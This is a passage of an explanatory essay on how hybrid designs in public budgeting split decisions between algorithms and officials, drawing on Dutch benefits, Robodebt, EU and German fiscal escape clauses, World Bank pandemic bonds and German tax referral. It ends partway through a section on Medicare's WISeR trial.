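# Algorithms in public budgeting: hybrid designs that leave novel cases to people

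## What does it mean to let an algorithm allocate public money?

An algorithm is a finite series of defined steps that turns an input into an output. Governments used algorithms to hand out money long before they had computers. A school grant of a fixed sum per pupil follows an algorithm, as does a pension that rises with years of service. A computer program can now apply the same steps to millions of people overnight, and in many cases no official opens the individual file.

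An allocation decision sets how much public money goes to a programme, place, organisation or person. Letting an algorithm allocate money can mean that software makes this decision outright, or only that it supplies a forecast, score or summary for an official to act on. The difference matters because an official may have discretion, the legal power to choose among outcomes by judging the particular case. An official with discretion can depart from the calculation when it is plainly wrong. Hybrid designs are attempts to combine automation with discretion. A system decides some cases, and people decide others or may change the system's results.

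### Three levels of allocation

At the highest level, a government divides money between programmes. Each year a parliament votes on how much to spend on programmes such as roads, hospitals and the weather service. These decisions are few and very large, and the programmes compete for a limited total.

Governments often divide money between places or organisations through a formula grant, in which a law or policy sets an equation and data about each recipient supply the inputs. A simple example is the United Kingdom's Barnett formula, which governs changes in funding for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. When the Treasury raises planned spending on a service in England, the basic formula multiplies the rise by the extent to which the devolved government runs that service itself, and then by its population as a share of England's. If the rise is £100 million, the devolved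 government runs the whole service, and its population is a tenth of England's, its funding goes up by £10 million.

At the lowest level, money goes to individuals, as benefits or as budgets for their care. Dutch child benefit is a good example because people now do so little of the work. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how a municipality registers a birth and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. Software there prepares an application, which the parents only have to check. When the child turns 6 or 12, the amount changes without a new application. Australia's aged-care funding tool, which turns an assessment of an older person's needs into a level of support, also belongs at this level.

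The number of decisions grows at lower levels of budgeting, from one national budget to just under two million claimants in the Dutch scheme in 2014. That volume is probably the main reason automation has gone furthest at the lowest level.

### Kinds of system

Software that pays benefits is typically a rule-based system, which applies conditions and formulas that people wrote in advance. The designers represent the relevant facts as data, such as a child's age or a household's income. They write the legal conditions as instructions, so that the program can test each one and calculate the amount. An official who doubts a result can trace it to the step that produced it. However, the designers must decide beforehand what every vague word in the law means, and facts without a data field don't affect the result.

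To build a statistical model, developers give a training procedure many past cases, often with their known outcomes, and the procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match those outcomes reasonably well. The model then uses correlations from the past cases to make predictions about new ones. These correlations may not reflect causes, and they hold only as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

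France's public finance directorate has a model for spotting municipalities in financial trouble. According to the OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), the directorate first scored municipalities with an algorithm that used historical tax and financial data. It later trained a model on four years of data to predict the fifth. In a 2022 experiment with 2,500 municipalities, the new model identified around 40% as facing difficulties. The older algorithm had missed around 17% of those, or about 170 municipalities, though it is unclear how many of them were really heading for trouble. Municipalities that the model flags get advice and help with corrective measures, but the model does not set their grants, so it does not allocate public money.

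Language models, which produce text in reply to a request, are also statistical models, trained on very large amounts of text. During the debates on the 2024 budget, France's finance ministry used one to summarise 94% of 5,400 parliamentary amendments in ten minutes, with an error rate that the OECD puts at 5 to 10%. If that is the share of summaries with errors, roughly 250 to 500 of them were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a first sorting of amendments when staff who know the budget are at hand, but it would be alarming in a system that settled benefit claims.

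### Advising and deciding

So the kind of system matters less, for some purposes, than what happens to its output. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, use a four-step scale that they take from the researcher Boos:

- Preparing: the algorithm supplies information and a person keeps full control.
- Suggesting: the algorithm recommends a decision, which a person must approve or override, that is, replace with a different result on that person's own authority.
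- Offloading: the algorithm's decision takes effect unless a person steps in.
- Superseding: no person takes part.

The big change is from suggesting decisions to offloading them. If an overworked official does nothing with an algorithm's suggestion, no decision goes out, but once the decision is offloaded, doing nothing amounts to agreeing. Both arrangements involve a person, so readers learn little from a statement that "a person remains involved."

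Finance ministries, which work mostly at the level of programmes, have largely kept algorithms to advisory roles. The OECD sorts their uses of AI into task automation (data entry, form processing), prediction (forecasting revenue or spotting fiscal risks) and prescription, which would include suggesting how to divide a budget. It found that most ministries were working on the first two. Its chapter *AI in public financial management* gives examples. Brazil's treasury cut the time needed to classify state and municipal spending from 1,000 hours of human work to 8. South Korea's financial management system draws on 63 other systems to look for fiscal risks in real time. A Swedish agency built a model for forecasting national output that shows how much each variable influences the forecast, because the best forecasting models tend to be opaque and a finance ministry has to defend its forecasts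 in public.

Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management*, a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund, report that fewer than a quarter of budget and accounting departments in OECD countries were using AI or robotic process automation (software that carries out clerical steps) in 2022. That survey came before the spread of generative AI, so the figure may be out of date. The note also describes AI agents that validate data and handle workflow approvals during budget preparation, but only as a possibility.

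More recent evidence also suggests that finance ministries make modest use of AI. Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* (2026) draws on interviews with ten senior finance-ministry leaders. All their ministries were at least experimenting with AI, largely for generic office work such as summaries, presentations and meeting minutes, and nearly all the leaders cited data and security barriers. One government was developing a "Budget Bot" to bring together historical data for fiscal advice. Microsoft, the study's knowledge partner, sells AI tools and has no obvious interest in showing such modest use, which makes the findings easier to believe.

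Russia may be going further. *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026) reported in November that the finance ministry already uses AI in considering requests for spending items and in forecasting revenue, and wants full integration by the next budget cycle. Considering spending requests is closer to allocation than anything in the French or Swedish examples. But the same article mentions three pilot projects, and a month earlier *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (Ведомости, 2026) had described the forecasting models as a plan. It seems most likely that the ministry is running a trial in which software screens requests for officials.

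### Budgeting by rule, without software

It would be wrong to infer that people divide money between programmes by fresh judgment each year. In 1966 the political scientists Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, in which they compared simple equations with the requests and appropriations of 56 non-defence agencies of the United States government from 1947 to 1963. (An appropriation is the sum that Congress votes.) Write x for an agency's request, y for its appropriation and t for the year. The most basic pair of equations is:

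x_t = βy_{t−1} + ξ_t

y_t = αx_t + η_t

The agency asks for a fixed multiple, β, of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed proportion, α, of that request. The terms ξ and η are random disturbances that average zero. Substituting the first equation into the second and ignoring the disturbances makes this year's appropriation αβ times last year's. For example, if β = 1.10 and α = 0.95, an agency that received $100 million last year asks for $110 million and gets $104.5 million. Its appropriation grows by 4.5% a year as long as α and β stay the same. In other versions, the agency can react to the gap between what it requested and what it received last year.

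Stable linear rules of this sort accurately described the outcomes for more than half of the agencies. This is a little less surprising than it sounds, because almost any steadily growing series can be predicted closely from its previous value. Still, the result fitted what Wildavsky had learned from talking to participants, which was that nobody can rethink an entire budget every year, so they start from the last one and argue about the change.

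The three authors put small departures from their rule into the disturbance terms. Where a statistical test indicated that an agency's coefficients had changed, they divided the period at that "shift point" and fitted separate values before and after it. They examined the remaining deviant cases one at a time for particular causes, such as a change of policy or a large new programme. Their theory was a rule for ordinary years together with a list of exceptions that somebody had to explain by reading the record.

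Their 1974 follow-up, *Towards A Predictive Theory of Government Expenditure*, tried to bring some of those outside causes into the model by treating budgeting as a political process that responds to economic and social conditions. Later work was more critical of the original theory. *The Theory of the Budgetary Process* (Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery, 1987), which covered fiscal years 1948 to 1984, called the theory unusually successful but said that research had reopened the question of how much party politics mattered, and that the institutional roles on which the theory rested had changed. A rule can describe behaviour very well for fifteen years and then stop doing so because the roles of the people involved change.

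Unlike an automated system, the equations described what officials and legislators did without binding anyone. Congress could double an agency's budget or abolish the agency at any time, and the equation's prediction for that year would have been wrong.

### From caseworker to programmer

When software applies the rule, that freedom moves elsewhere. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis gave the best-known account of where it goes, which Zouridis and colleagues have since restated and updated. They write about large agencies that make millions of individual decisions, such as tax offices, benefit agencies and collectors of traffic fines. They make no claims about schools, courts or police forces.

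Such agencies began as what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucracies. Officials dealt with applicants in person, under rules that left much to their judgment, and had too little time to examine everything. In the Netherlands at that time, few policy areas had detailed rules and outside checks were weak, so officials relied largely on the informal codes of their office. Some of these codes were unwise. For example, officials gave women students a lower study grant because they assumed the women could sew their own clothes.

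In the screen-level bureaucracy that followed, officials enter the information from a form into a system and check the result. They keep some discretion in how they interpret the form and enter the information. An official who thinks a result is unjust can sometimes get a different one by entering the information differently.

In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides most cases, using data that citizens enter online or that other public registers supply. The most powerful people in the organisation are now those who build and refine the software, although they never see an individual case. If a benefit depends on income, for example, someone has to decide which register counts as proof of income and over what period. A caseworker might have decided this differently for a seasonal worker and a salaried clerk, but the programmer decides it once for everybody. Governments also sometimes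 adapt the law to fit the software. Agencies pass their results on to each other as well. In the Netherlands, the tax decision also establishes a person's official income, which other bodies use for means-tested schemes, so one choice of definition can affect people who have never dealt with the office that made it.

The 2002 account has critics. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report a 2007 study of two Dutch cases in which Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that operational staff still had room for interpretation but that automation had hidden it. In their review of 21 empirical studies, Putri and Syahrina found that officials lost more discretion in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised, than in social welfare. They found that police officers kept the most, but that result rests on a single study, as does the one for courts. The 2002 account holds up reasonably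 well for mass benefits and taxes, where most automated allocation happens.

### Routine and novel cases

If a programmer's choice applies to everybody, the results depend heavily on whether the programmer anticipated everybody's circumstances. A case is routine if the designers of the rule or model took its relevant facts into account, and novel if it has a relevant fact, or a combination of facts, that they did not anticipate. Which facts are relevant depends on the purpose of the payment and the law behind it. For example, benefit formulas leave out a claimant's favourite colour, but that doesn't make any case novel because the colour is irrelevant to the payment.

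Novel cases need not be rare, hard or high-stakes, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme began looking for overpaid welfare benefits in 2016. According to the OECD, an algorithm compared the fortnightly income that people had reported with their annual income from tax records, spread evenly over the year. A person might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which the person truthfully reported no income, and so creates a false debt.

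Uneven earnings were common enough that the scheme sent out 470,000 incorrect debt notices. An official with the right payslips could have settled each case by comparing two figures, though many people struggled to produce payslips from years before. The false debts ranged from trivial to ruinous, and one of 50 dollars came from the same unanticipated fact as one of 5,000. Conversely, a program can anticipate cases that are rare or high-stakes. Triplets are rare, but a child-benefit program that takes the number of children as an input pays for them without difficulty. A pension that is somebody's only income is high-stakes but may be completely routine.

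The boundary is the test that determines whether a case stays with the system or goes to a person, and a referral is the sending of a case across that boundary before a decision takes effect. Sometimes the law sets part of the boundary by reserving a decision for a person; otherwise the agency sets it. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and that officials decided the rest, either because of a possible fraud risk or because a case had international aspects and the database held too little information. The tax administration left about 90% of 11 million returns a year to the computer and used fraud-risk rules to select the others. Suspicion and missing data are sensible grounds for a referral, but they don't identify novel cases. A family with complete records, no fraud flag and a circumstance that no designer had thought of would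 have stayed with the computer.

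## Why would a budget rule leave room for discretion?

A family like that gets the wrong amount because somebody set the rule before the family's case came up. An agency could avoid this by having an official judge every claim on its facts, but that is slow and expensive, and officials make mistakes too. Lawyers and economists have worked out fairly precisely when to fix the answer in advance and when to leave it open. Their reasoning applies at every level of allocation, from a single benefit claim to a national budget. The exceptions to limits on government borrowing are among the best documented.

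### Rules, standards and the number of cases

The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when an official or a judge decides what it means for the case at hand. For example, "£12,000 for each kilometre of flooded road" is a rule, and "the reasonable cost of repairing flooded roads" is a standard.

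A rule costs more to write than a standard because its drafters have to find out what repairs generally cost, argue about the figure and put it into law or software. But a standard costs more to apply, because an official has to repeat some of that research for each claim. A rule therefore pays for itself when the same kind of case comes up often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs £600,000 to research, draft and program, and saves £48 of an official's time on each claim. It would break even at 12,500 claims. The Dutch child benefit scheme, with nearly two million claimants, would reach that number in its first round of payments, but a fund for towns below a burst dam might not receive that many claims in a century.

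Kaplow adds that people can usually find out what a rule requires with less effort and expense than they can predict how someone will apply a standard, so rules influence what people do beforehand more than standards do. A council that knows the rate per kilometre can hire a contractor the morning after the flood, while one that can claim only "reasonable" costs may wait for approval or pay for advice.

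Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can have forty categories of road, and an official who applies a standard can use one rule of thumb for all of them. If a rule fits badly, its drafters can add categories, but each one takes work to write and is worth that work only if enough claims fall into it. The drafters will therefore leave out some circumstances on purpose and others because nobody thought of them. An official who sees the claim later at least knows what happened.

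All this depends on the official wanting what the drafters wanted, which is a big assumption in budgeting. A minister who decides what counts as a reasonable budget for their own department has an obvious interest in setting it high.

### A spender who knows more and wants more

The economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, built a model of this kind of conflict. Their main example is a person who is tempted to save too little, but they also apply the mathematics to a constitution that limits what a government may spend. The country has resources y to divide between public services, g, and private consumption, c, so g + c can be at most y. The value of public services varies with circumstances, and θ measures it. A high θ might mean an epidemic or a failed harvest. Citizens want to maximise

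θU(g) + W(c)

and the government wants to maximise

(θ/β)U(g) + W(c)

The functions U and W convert spending into welfare, and each extra euro adds no more than the one before it. The parameter β, a number between 0 and 1, measures the bias toward spending. Dividing by β inflates the value of public services, so a smaller β means a stronger bias.

Only the government learns the true θ, while citizens know which values are possible and how likely each one is. If the government had no bias, citizens could let it spend as it liked. If an outsider could observe θ and prove it, the constitution could list the right spending for each value. But when a biased government alone knows θ, any freedom to respond to real needs is also freedom to overspend. Citizens in the model cannot use fines or rewards, so they can only choose which levels of spending to permit.

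As a numerical example, let U be the logarithm and W(c) equal c. The citizens' preferred spending is then θ, and the government's is θ/β. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 billion euros and β is 0.8, so the government always wants to spend a quarter more than the citizens do.

Amador and colleagues found that the best constitution always includes a limit on spending. In the example, a government with a true need above 120 billion wants more than 150 billion, which no possible need would justify, so citizens gain nothing by giving way. The best cap is lower still. It starts to bind at a need of θ_p, where

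θ_p/β = the average of θ over all values from θ_p upwards

The left side is what the government wants to spend when the need is θ_p. The right side is the average amount citizens would want across all the cases that the cap affects. The two sides are equal at θ_p = 100, because the government then wants 125 billion, and needs between 100 and 150 also average 125. The cap is therefore 125 billion. When the need is 80, the government spends 100, and citizens accept the excess to preserve flexibility. When the need is 140, the government can spend only 125, which is too little. With a milder bias, β = 0.9, the cap rises to about 136 billion and binds in 27% of cases instead of half.

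The paper's main result is a condition under which the constitution needs only a cap. The condition is that (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) does not fall as θ rises towards θ_p, where f(θ) is the probability density of need θ and F(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or less. Roughly, larger needs must not become rarer too suddenly. The even spread in the example satisfies this condition, as do many common distributions. Where it fails, citizens can do better with a more complicated rule, such as one that bans a middle range of spending.

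Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the other results. Both concern "money burning", in which the spender may choose an option only if some resources are wasted. They showed that the best arrangement can include waste even when there are only two possible needs, and that when needs vary over a continuous range, waste can apply at the highest need. The proof that a plain cap is enough under the density condition uses neither corrected result, so the argument for spending caps still seems to hold.

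### Letting the spender ask for more

In the example, the cap does the most harm when the need is 140 or 150 billion, and citizens might be willing to pay to find out whether such a need is real. Halac and Yared (2020) model this option in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A principal (here, the citizens) can, at a cost, verify the information of an agent (the government) who knows more and is biased towards higher spending. If the cost is small enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The government may spend up to the threshold without asking. To spend more, it must request verification, and it then gets the amount that the verified need justifies.

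A government that asks to exceed the threshold may spend only its verified need, which discourages frivolous requests. For simplicity, this example keeps the threshold at 125 billion, although the best threshold would shift once verification became possible. A government with a true need of 110 billion can spend 125 billion without asking, but verification would entitle it to only 110 billion, so it does not ask. A government with a need of 140 billion gains 15 billion by asking. Only governments whose need exceeds 125 billion make requests, which is a quarter of all cases, and citizens pay for verification only in those cases.

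If verification is expensive, citizens may do best to require it only for a middle range of spending and to allow some higher amounts unchecked. This is probably because a government with a moderate need doesn't want to spend the high amount, even with its bias. A parliament seems unlikely to adopt such a scheme. The scheme also depends on a promise to impose inefficient outcomes after some verifications. Halac and Yared found that if citizens cannot make that promise credible, a threshold with an escape clause is best however much verification costs.

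The argument requires a verifier who doesn't share the government's bias and can discover the truth. The model also assumes needs of a known kind, where citizens can list every possible θ and just don't know which one has occurred. But in their earlier *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (2014), Halac and Yared accept that real fiscal constitutions cannot spell out a policy for every shock, and they point to France and Germany, which informally dropped the European Union's fiscal rules in 2003. A limit without a workable exit may therefore not hold for long.

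### What perfect sorting would be worth

The same reasoning applies to an agency that makes thousands of smaller decisions. An invented example shows roughly how much a hybrid design could gain. Suppose every case has a correct amount, and the loss from a decision is the square of its error in thousands of pounds. The rule is off by £3,000 on a routine case, for a loss of 9, and by £20,000 on a novel case, for a loss of 400.

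An official does equally well on routine and novel cases. The official's awards are 6 too high on average (the bias) and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4 (the noise). The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, or 36 + 16 = 52. If 5% of cases are novel, the average losses are as follows.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Average loss |
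|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 400 | 28.55 |
| Officials alone | 52 on every case | 52 |
| Hybrid with perfect sorting | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 52 | 11.15 |

Novel cases make up 5% of the total but account for 20 of the rule's 28.55 points. Officials alone would do better than the rule alone only if more than about 11% of cases were novel. The hybrid does better than both at any mixture of routine and novel cases. This is expected, because the example assumes that the agency sorts every case correctly and at no cost. Real agencies refer some routine cases and miss some novel ones. The cost of referral matters less here, because moving one novel case to an official saves 348 points.

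The size of the hybrid's advantage also depends heavily on squaring the errors, which lets a few large mistakes dominate the total. If the loss is instead the size of the error, and the official's noise follows a normal curve, the average loss is 3.85 for the rule, about 6.2 for officials and about 3.2 for the hybrid. The hybrid then cuts the rule's loss by 18%, compared with 61% when errors are squared. Squaring is reasonable when a single error of £20,000 can make somebody lose their home and twenty errors of £1,000 would not. It is harder to defend for grants between large organisations that can absorb a bad year.

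The official's accuracy is perhaps the most generous assumption, because officials have had the least practice with novel cases. If they were wrong by 20 on those cases, as the rule is, referral would gain nothing. But if their bias were halved to 3, their loss would fall to 25, and officials deciding every case would do better than the rule.

The example also leaves out attempts to influence which cases count as novel. A claimant who knows that officials award 6 too much on average would want every case to count as novel. This is the main difficulty with whole budgets, because the government that wants to spend usually also announces the emergency.

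### The European Union's general escape clause

An escape clause suspends a budget rule when stated exceptional conditions hold. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits member governments' deficits and debts, with reference values of 3% and 60% of gross domestic product (GDP). Reforms in 2011 added a general escape clause for a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the Union as a whole. "Severe" has no numerical definition, so the clause is a standard in Kaplow's sense.

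The European Commission's *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020), a communication of 20 March, called the pandemic a major economic shock that was already doing significant damage. A narrower flexibility was available, under which the Commission would use data from governments to assess how much spending was eligible, but the Commission judged that the scale of the crisis called for something more far-reaching. Three days later, the finance ministers agreed that the condition for using the clause was met, according to EU Reporter's *Coronavirus finance ministers agree to the use of the general escape clause* (2020).

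The Commission proposed the exception, and ministers from the governments that wanted to spend confirmed it, without needing the agreement of any independent body. This made little difference in March 2020 because the coming downturn was obvious, and an independent assessor would have reached the same conclusion, probably more slowly. The Union's output fell by around 6% that year.

Ending the exception was harder. In March 2021 the Commission proposed testing whether economic activity in the Union or the euro area had returned to its level at the end of 2019, which EU Reporter's *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023* describes as the key quantitative criterion. Based on forecasts at the time, the European Commission (2021) expected to keep the clause for 2022 and deactivate it as of 2023. Output regained its end-2019 level around the end of 2021, sooner than that timetable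 implied, but the clause remained in force until the end of 2023.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices explain much of the extension. The economy commissioner, Paolo Gentiloni, told reporters in March 2023 that the clause had helped governments cushion the shocks of both Covid and the war, and that the economy had since stabilised (Table.Media, *Brussels announces end to suspension of debt rules*, 2023). The war was a good reason for an exception, but the suspension continued under the declaration that ministers had made in 2020 for a different emergency. Governments were also negotiating new fiscal rules and had little wish to return to the old ones in the meantime, which was a much weaker reason for keeping them suspended.

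### The national clause and defence

The new rules, which took effect in 2024, set each country a path for its net expenditure. They also include a national escape clause, which applies to one country at a time. A government qualifies if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances and the extra spending does not endanger the sustainability of those finances over the medium term. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, must set a time limit.

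In March 2025 the Commission invited every member state to use this clause for defence. A government requests activation, the Commission recommends it and the Council activates the clause (European Commission, 2025). The government may then depart from its spending path. EU Reporter (2025) gives the limit as 1.5% of GDP in each year up to 2028. The exact amount is set only when the figures for actual spending come in. A government that asked for room to buy air defences but spent the money on pensions would in principle fail that later check.

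Finance ministers activated the clause for 15 countries on 8 July 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and others followed. According to Bion's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility* (2026), Spain became the eighteenth on 12 June 2026, which brought the total to two-thirds of the Union's members. Their circumstances were serious, but by 2025 the war in Ukraine had lasted three years, and most of these governments expected to spend more on defence for a long time. When most members use an exception for a lasting change of priorities, it works more like an amendment to the rule.

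In *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure*, a paper for the Brussels research institute Bruegel, Pench (2025) called the 1.5% cap legally questionable and considered the measure's scope and enforcement uncertain. The legal objection may be sound, but the clause is still more tightly designed than its 2020 predecessor. It names a purpose, an amount and a closing date, and includes a check on what governments spent. It will be clear only after 2028 whether the closing date holds.

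After the war in Iran pushed up energy costs in 2026, the Commission offered to widen the same clause to cover some measures against dependence on fossil fuels. *Patto Ue, più flessibilità per la sicurezza energetica* (Mannelli, 2026) reports that a government that wants this has to list its planned measures and estimate their effect on the public accounts. More than three and a half months after the proposal, only Italy and Greece had applied. Euractiv's *Crise énergétique : les craintes du marché obligataire entravent les plans de l'UE* attributes the reluctance to fear of the bond market, where borrowing costs had jumped. On 9 October the Commission approved the extension for Greece alone, which the Greek news site iefimerida expected to allow about a billion euros of investment.

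So lenders acted as a check that the clause did not include. But they are an unreliable check because they care about repayment. They may punish a government in trouble for justified spending while ignoring waste by a government with good credit.

### Germany's debt brake and the 60 billion euros

In Germany, an outside body did examine the use of an escape clause. The country's constitution has contained a "debt brake" since 2009. The brake limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. The government could borrow more in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that was beyond the state's control and substantially harmed its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to approve the exception and adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt.

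The Bundestag declared such an emergency for 2020 because of the pandemic, and again for 2021 and 2022. For 2021 it authorised 60 billion euros more borrowing than the government turned out to need. A new coalition took office that December. Early in 2022 it passed a supplementary budget for 2021 that moved the unused borrowing authority into a fund for climate and energy projects, for spending in later years. The coalition argued that the pandemic had held back investment and that public money would help the economy recover. A group of 197 opposition members challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

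On 15 November 2023 the court declared the supplementary budget void for three reasons. First, parliament had not adequately explained how the borrowing would help to overcome the crisis, and the court held that parliament must explain more as the original event recedes. Second, parliament could not use an emergency declared for one year to store up borrowing for later ones. Third, parliament had passed the supplementary budget for 2021 after the year had ended. The court did not dispute that the pandemic was an emergency, and it left parliament considerable latitude in judging how to respond to one.

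In the theory's terms, the court verified the spender's claim and had no stake in the spending. It checked whether the reasons, purpose and dates were consistent, without deciding how severe an emergency must be, which judges would find difficult. An official reviewing an override request could check the same things.

However, the ruling came almost two years after parliament moved the funds, and by then the government had made plans that relied on that money. In December 2023 parliament declared an emergency for that year as well, to cover borrowing that the ruling had put in doubt. Disputes over later budgets helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

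Germany eventually changed the rule. In March 2025 a two-thirds majority amended the constitution to exempt defence and some related spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake and to permit a separate 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The European limits still applied, so Germany also needed the national escape clause, which the Council activated later in 2025, as StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany's defence spending plans* reported. Openly amending the constitution is a more honest way to pay for a permanent need than declaring repeated emergencies, but a government can do it only with the support of two-thirds of parliament.

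### A mechanical trigger

If governments cannot judge their own emergencies impartially, a formula might do it better. The World Bank tried this with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, created after outside money was slow to arrive during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. The facility began work in 2017, and its insurance part raised $425 million of cover, $320 million from investors in "pandemic bonds" and the rest through similar contracts called swaps. Investors received interest, but if an outbreak met published conditions, they lost some or all of their money, which went to poor countries.

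No official had to declare an emergency. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- At least twelve weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- Total deaths had reached a set number.
- At least two countries had each recorded 20 or more deaths.
- Confirmed cases in the countries that borrow from the Bank were still growing, by a statistical test.

A modelling company, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations from public data. The twelve weeks ended in late March 2020, the same week that European finance ministers agreed to use their general escape clause. The growth condition then delayed payment until mid-April. The insurance paid $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, and at the end of April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

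Before the pandemic, in 2019, Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* that the conditions delayed payment until it was too late to stop an outbreak. For example, the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because it required 20 deaths in a second country and only a handful of people died in Uganda. Critics also complained that investors had collected generous interest in the meantime. The growth condition is also weak because it counts confirmed cases, and a poor country with few tests will confirm few.

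The Bank replied that donors, not poor countries, had paid for the insurance. It had designed the bonds for rare outbreaks that cross borders, and investors would cover only risks they could model and confirm with public data. This fairly explains the conditions, since a vague one such as "a serious outbreak" would have led to higher premiums or litigation. But the Bank thereby concedes much of the criticism, because the insurers' needs, rather than the patients', determined the timing.

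The trigger did have advantages over the clauses for governments. No recipient could argue its way to a payment, and the exception ended by itself once the money was gone, while the European clause of 2020 lasted for almost four years. But a mechanical trigger is itself a rule, so, as Kaplow's argument would predict, its drafters had to imagine the emergency in advance, down to the number of deaths and which side of a border they fall on. The facility had a separate cash window for outbreaks that did not meet the insurance conditions, with more room for judgment about when to pay. About 60 million dollars reached the Ebola response in Congo through that window. The Bank let the bonds expire in July 2020 and did not replace them.

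## How do hybrid designs divide the work between system and official?

The World Bank's facility paired its formula with a cash window for outbreaks that the formula did not fit. Agencies that handle thousands of individual claims similarly let a system settle most cases and have some route by which the rest can reach a person. Depending on the route, an official may see an unusual case before anyone learns the result, or only months after the claimant received the wrong amount.

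Researchers often sort the designs by how much people take part, as the scale from preparing to superseding does. In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) recommend more human control when some relevant facts are unstructured or unknown in advance, when it is unclear which law applies, or when the decision has to balance competing interests. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that a case meets those conditions, and the degree of human involvement doesn't determine who does. It is more useful to ask of each design who notices that a case is unusual, who decides it, who has to do the work of asking, and what happens if nobody notices.

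### Referral before the decision: German income tax

German income tax is a well-developed example of referral before a decision. Since 2017 the Fiscal Code, Germany's general law on tax procedure, has allowed tax offices to assess a return entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to deal with it. Tax assessments mostly bring money in, but the same design could be used for benefits or grants.

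The taxpayer files a return, usually online. Employers, pension funds and health insurers have already sent in much of the data. A risk management system then checks the return, and if nothing stops it, the computer calculates the tax and issues the assessment. Four things can take a return out of this process:

- A risk filter flags an entry, such as a deduction that is much larger than last year's.
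- The computer picks the return at random for a full examination.
- An official selects the return.
- The taxpayer writes in a free-text field that the form provides for this purpose.

Section 88 of the code covers the filters, the random selection and the official's right to select cases. It also requires tax offices to check regularly whether the risk system works. Section 150 requires the free-text field, where taxpayers can enter anything they think needs an official's attention. Section 155 makes an entry in that field a reason for an official to handle the case.

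The filters are good at finding the kinds of cases their designers expected, but weak at finding novel ones. The tax administration also keeps the filters' details secret where publishing them would help people evade tax, so an honest taxpayer can't tell whether a filter will detect an unusual circumstance.

Random selection doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but it reaches few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office picks 2% of returns at random and that 300 returns share a circumstance nobody anticipated. Officials would see it about six times on average, and the chance that they miss it altogether is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If only 20 returns share the circumstance, that chance rises to 67%. Even when officials find it in six returns, the other 294 taxpayers still get the computer's answer unless the office goes back and looks for them.

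The free-text field fills part of this gap. A translator might rent a room for four months because a burst pipe has made her home office unusable. The form has fields for a home office and for a second household near a workplace, but neither quite fits. She can explain this in two sentences, and her return goes to an official without her having to prove that her case is exceptional.

But the translator has to realise that the fact matters, and someone who trusts the form may assume that a fact with no field of its own is irrelevant. People also use the free-text field for remarks that no official needs to read. These waste a few minutes of an official's time, while a missed novel case can cost the taxpayer a lot of money.

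If nobody notices that a return needs an official, the computer's assessment takes effect and normally becomes final unless the taxpayer objects within a month. An official who does get the return mainly judges what happened and which provision covers it, because tax law fixes the amount once the facts are clear. A separate provision of the code allows a lower tax where the full amount would be inequitable in the particular case.

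### A system that may grant but not refuse: Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is the United States' federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people. In its traditional form, it pays doctors for each service and seldom requires approval beforehand. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial introduced prior authorisation, a check before treatment that Medicare will pay, for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of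 prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

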